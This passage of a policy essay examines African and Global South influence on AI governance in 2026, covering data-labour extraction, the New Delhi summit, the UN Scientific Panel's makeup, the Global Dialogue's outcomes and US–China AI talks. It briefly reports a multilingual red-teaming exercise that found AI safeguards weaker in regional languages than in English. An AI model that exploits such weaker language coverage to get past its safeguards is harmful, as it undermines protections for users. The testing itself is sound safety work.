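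Nigeria's regulators got further, fining Meta and WhatsApp $220 million after a 38-month investigation, partly for sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The fine is one of the few sums of money in the evidence, but it doesn't measure what the data was worth.

Studies of data workers are more direct. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents a task. That sounds very low, but one can't work out her hourly wage without knowing how long a task takes, and she is only one person. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, draws on consultations and earlier research to describe precarious conditions among content moderators and data workers. The Global Fairness Initiative blames the deliberate use of informal arrangements for lower wages and minimal social protection. These sources agree, but none uses a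 random sample of the workforce.

Nobody knows how large that workforce is. Adams and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate of 154 million to 435 million online gig workers, but data labelling is only part of that work. They also found that 78% of European countries have frameworks on labour protection and AI, compared with 5% of African countries. The gap shows that African workers are more exposed, but it doesn't measure how many have been harmed.

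A dataset from the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.io, a Swiss non-profit, comes closest to mapping where the value goes. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it traces data and knowledge from 39 African countries to subcontractors mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta and OpenAI. Only four of the outsourcing firms are in Africa. The dataset shows business relationships but not how much money each company keeps.

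Language coverage is easier to test. In a Singaporean exercise that Adams and colleagues describe, testers tried to get around AI systems' safeguards in ten Asia-Pacific languages and found them weaker in regional languages than in English. One likely cause of poor coverage is that developers have taken too little data from a place. Khusoko reports that South Africa's Human Rights Commission found African government documents missing from training data because machines couldn't read them. By March 2025 government publishers had promised to fix this. If AI companies now train on those documents without paying, people will disagree about whether that is inclusion or extraction.

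This is part of why extraction is much harder to measure than membership or compute. Governments publish lists of signatories, and researchers can count data centres. Measuring extraction requires comparing what a place gave with what it got back, and companies keep most of the contracts secret. Data rarely has a market price, and a model mixes material from so many countries that nobody can say how much of its revenue depends on labels from Nairobi. Even with perfect accounts, people would disagree about what a fair return is. AI companies could settle some of the simpler questions by publishing which subcontractors they use in each country, how many people work for those subcontractors, and their hourly pay.

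## What happened when the forums became more inclusive

In 2026, two forums opened up in ways the Observatory had wanted. India hosted the first of the AI summits to take place in the Global South, and the UN held the first Global Dialogue, which every member state could attend. If too few seats had been the main obstacle, their results should have been closer to what Africans were asking for.

### The New Delhi summit

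The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February. More than half a million people attended, along with delegations from over a hundred countries and international organisations, according to a 2026 policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. Most attendees presumably came for the talks and took no part in the negotiations.

By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration. Its seven themes include wider access to AI resources, skills, and secure and trusted AI. The signatories only took note of several voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to basic AI resources and a shared set of safety tools and benchmarks, which is about the weakest support they could have given them.

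Frontier developers and Indian firms made the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. They promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice, which could give governments data for policy, and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures, similar to the Singaporean exercise that found weaker safeguards in regional languages. The companies are supposed to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, so a summit meant to give the Global South more say relies partly on a reporting system that the G7 started. The African Observatory on Responsible AI welcomed the commitments in its UN submission but called for stronger implementation.

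The Global Center used the summit mainly to build alliances. It and its partners launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI there. The network is a group of 15 organisations that studies AI harms and promotes locally grounded approaches to safety. Members include the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, but also a lab owned by Cognizant, an American technology company. A Microsoft executive, Kenya's technology envoy and a UN official spoke at the launch.

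The Global Center on AI Governance is also the secretariat of the Africa–Asia AI Policymaker Network, which connects policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. In New Delhi the network held a closed-door discussion of AI infrastructure, regulation and safety, and later published a document drawing on the summit discussions. Officials may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders can't tell whether any government changed its position. The Global Center credits neither network with changing the declaration, and doesn't mention Adeleke in its account of either.

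These alliances may be more useful in other forums, such as the UN's Scientific Panel. Its members include Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras belongs to the Global South Network.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives one country for each of the 40 experts. Sorting those countries by UN regional group allows a comparison with the UN's membership:

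| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of Panel | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |

If seats were shared out by number of countries, Africa would have 11 members instead of eight. Western Europe and its allies have two and a half times the share they would get that way. By population, though, Africa's share is about right, and Asia has a stronger case for more members.

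The Panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue in July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the Panel found the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to it. The Panel put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Its report makes no policy recommendations, but African delegations can now cite a UN panel for a claim that used to come mostly from advocates.

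### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so 30 member states sent none. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. Other official counts range from about 2,200 to more than 4,200 participants.

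The organisers consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry and a human rights group from the same country may want different things from the UN, so it is hard to speak of a single Global South position.

The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

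- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
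- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Capacity appears in two of the four, so the governments' priority did reach the summary, but its inclusion doesn't require anyone to pay for anything.

Five civil society coalitions gave their own assessment in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs but found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They also asked the secretariat to help people from the Global South get visas to enter Switzerland.

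The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Dialogue has no mandate beyond that session, though the Panel's members serve for three years.

### How the Observatory's demands fared

| Demand | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles instead of detailed rules | Both meetings favoured voluntary frameworks, and the UN co-chairs backed interoperable approaches | Met |
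| Paid travel | Organisers made efforts to finance participation, but barriers such as visas remained | Partly met |
| Sessions in the Global South | India hosted a summit and Africa had a regional dialogue, but the main UN sessions are in Geneva and New York | Partly met |
| Evidence region by region | The Panel organised its report by subject, while companies promised usage data and tests in more languages | Partly met |
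| Commitments from companies | Companies made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi | Partly met |
| A public record of whose input counted | The published outcomes list themes, not whose proposals succeeded | Not met |
| A global compute fund | The UN Secretary-General proposed a broader AI fund, but neither meeting created one | Not met |
| Red lines and a human rights convention | The Secretary-General made red lines a priority, but the areas of convergence contain none | Not met |
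| Enforceable minimum standards | The Dialogue had no power to set them | Not met |
| Cross-border redress | Neither meeting set up a system for it | Not met |

The UN's Economic Commission for Africa organized the African regional dialogue, which it describes in *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* as helping to form a collective African voice. According to the Global Network Initiative, Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, mentioned efforts to fund participants' travel and acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue couldn't accommodate every member state.

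The forums tended to meet demands more fully when they asked governments to give up less, and the only demand they fully met asks for the least. It would be unfair to blame poor representation for the lack of a convention or enforceable standards, because a two-day meeting without binding powers could not have produced either.

A better test is the global fund that the UN's advisory body recommended in 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres included it in a report to the General Assembly the next year, and in New Delhi he asked for $3 billion to pay for skills, data capacity and affordable computing power in developing countries. Governments then ranked capacity-building first in the Geneva consultations. Poorer countries had seats and the Secretary-General's support, but they still couldn't make richer countries or companies pay.

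The successes are hard to trace to the Observatory. Guterres had proposed his fund before the Observatory asked for one, and the submission cites the New Delhi commitments, so it can't have caused them. A result may match a demand simply because many people wanted the same thing. Comparing drafts from before and after African delegations spoke would provide much better evidence of influence.

Both meetings also differed from earlier ones in ways other than who attended. India set the agenda in New Delhi, so the move towards development there may have come more from its role as host than from wider attendance. Two meetings are enough to show that wide attendance doesn't guarantee money or binding rules, but not to show how the texts would have differed if fewer Africans had attended.

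### Seats without capacity at home

In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a writer who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear agency, recalls senior officials from developing countries sitting in its decision-making meetings, though many of their countries had few scientists or institutions in the fields they oversaw. The writer expects the same pattern on the Scientific Panel, with talented individuals advancing by studying and working abroad while institutions at home stay weak.

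The Panel's members come from 37 countries, not the 40 given in the article. The writer also says that more than two-thirds of them originate from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. The UN's list doesn't include second nationalities, but by the nationalities it does give, the North's share is closer to half.

But the description fits several of the African members. Adji Bousso Dieng teaches at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zürich and Rita Orji in Canada. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works in Kenya, but for Microsoft. Vukosi Marivate and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende are at universities in South Africa and Uganda.

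Tegawendé Bissyandé's career is a good counterexample to Envoy, because it shows that someone who works abroad can still build an institution at home. He is a professor in Luxembourg and founded CITADEL, an AI research centre in Burkina Faso. In a statement published by AI4D, he describes being "anchored in both" a European institution and the realities of West Africa. CITADEL then helped six West African countries and the African Union's development agency write guidelines on responsible AI for French-speaking Africa.

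The lack of capacity remains a serious problem because the Panel depends on existing research. Okolo's *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future* (2026) cites a UN estimate that only about 5% of African AI researchers have the computing power they need. If researchers can't run the studies, the Panel's eight African members will have little African evidence to show their colleagues. The Envoy piece is therefore right that seats aren't enough, but this is hardly a reason to have fewer, and the Observatory asks for capacity too.

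The vote to appoint the Panel may be another sign of the problem. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, and 72 states didn't vote. Envoy says that small island states and smaller African countries were absent unusually often, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction. A shortage of diplomats seems at least as likely an explanation, since a small mission can't send someone to every meeting.

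### Action closer to home

Tombe and Kilungu think global governance is necessary but isn't enough, because people experience AI's harms locally. They give a persuasive example from Kenya. During the 2024 protests against a tax bill, networks of accounts promoted pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images, some of which showed demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. The government also ordered an internet shutdown. A stronger voice for Kenya at the UN would go to that same government, so Kenyans also need courts and regulators that can restrain the state.

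Money for compute may also come sooner from other sources. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion plan for AI in Africa in November 2025, and Okolo reports a separate $1 billion agreement with Ghana for an AI and innovation hub. Each is a third the size of the fund Guterres wants. Okolo warns that the Emirates have supported autocrats and paramilitary forces in Africa, so this money could carry political risks that a UN fund might avoid.

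Weapons are the clearest case for global rules, as Tombe and Kilungu themselves argue. They point to the reported use of an autonomous drone in Libya in 2020 and to the spread of armed drones in Sudan, Ethiopia and Mali. No African country can control the trade in armed drones alone, so one of their three recommendations is for more representation in a global forum, with the African Union taking part in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons.

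Research ICT Africa expects African governments to keep negotiating one by one with much larger powers unless their delegations arrive with a common position that treats the African Union's strategy as their baseline. It also wants national institutions to carry out whatever delegations agree abroad. The argument for national action is therefore mostly about what to do first.

### One Global South or several

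Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, divide the Global South into four types in *The Differentiated Global South* (2026). Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian countries balance outside rules against their own needs. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to shape rules and keep their autonomy. Pacific and Caribbean island states rely heavily on outside frameworks. Cai and Guan doubt that the countries of the Global South will soon form a third pole alongside the great powers.

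Events in the summer of 2026 support them. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. Ten days later, El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, though participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that few of the signatories were African.

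Cai and Guan suggest that countries cooperate on particular issues, such as the price of computing power or data in local languages, without pretending to agree on everything. The Africa–Asia network already works roughly like this. Their objection also weakens an argument about Africa less than one about the whole Global South, because they put most of the continent in a single group.

They go further and argue that inclusion depends on giving countries AI capability rather than seats in forums. That argument suits China, which presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build AI, and they wrote the report for a conference backed by the Chinese government. But the failure to create a compute fund suggests they have a point.

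### Small groups and the US–China talks

Another view is that nearly 200 governments will never agree on much, so smaller groups should go ahead. Bella Wilkinson made a version of this argument on a panel in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), she thinks universal consensus is out of reach in the current climate, but coalitions could align on priority issues. The coalitions she has in mind wouldn't be exclusive to AI powers, since they include countries with few resources, which might pool their compute.

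The participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion came closer to arguing for such a club. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. This makes sense for frontier models, because a promise not to release a dangerous system means most when it comes from a country whose companies can build one, and two governments can exchange a warning much faster than 193 can agree on a text.

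Small groups have their own failures, however. The G7 leaders' texts in June 2026 didn't mention the G7's own Hiroshima process. At Bletchley Park, Britain, Canada, the United States and other partners pledged £80 million for AI in sub-Saharan Africa, but Okolo has found few updates on the programme since. Small groups can also include poorer countries. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July, has about 44 members, including leaders from Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic.

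The harder problem for Adeleke's organisations is that the two leading AI powers have begun to talk directly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Washington had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

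It is too early to say that decisions have moved from the UN to this channel. The two governments have announced very little of substance, and the UN was never in charge of frontier models. National governments make some important decisions on their own anyway. When the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, even members of Pax Silica, Washington's own initiative, couldn't count on a say and wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models.

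Still, if Washington and Beijing do agree on rules for frontier models, wider UN membership will not give African governments a vote on them. Those governments could at least ask the two powers to share with the Scientific Panel what they learn from AI incidents. This would require little of the two powers, and a serious incident could affect countries that have no other way to hear about it.
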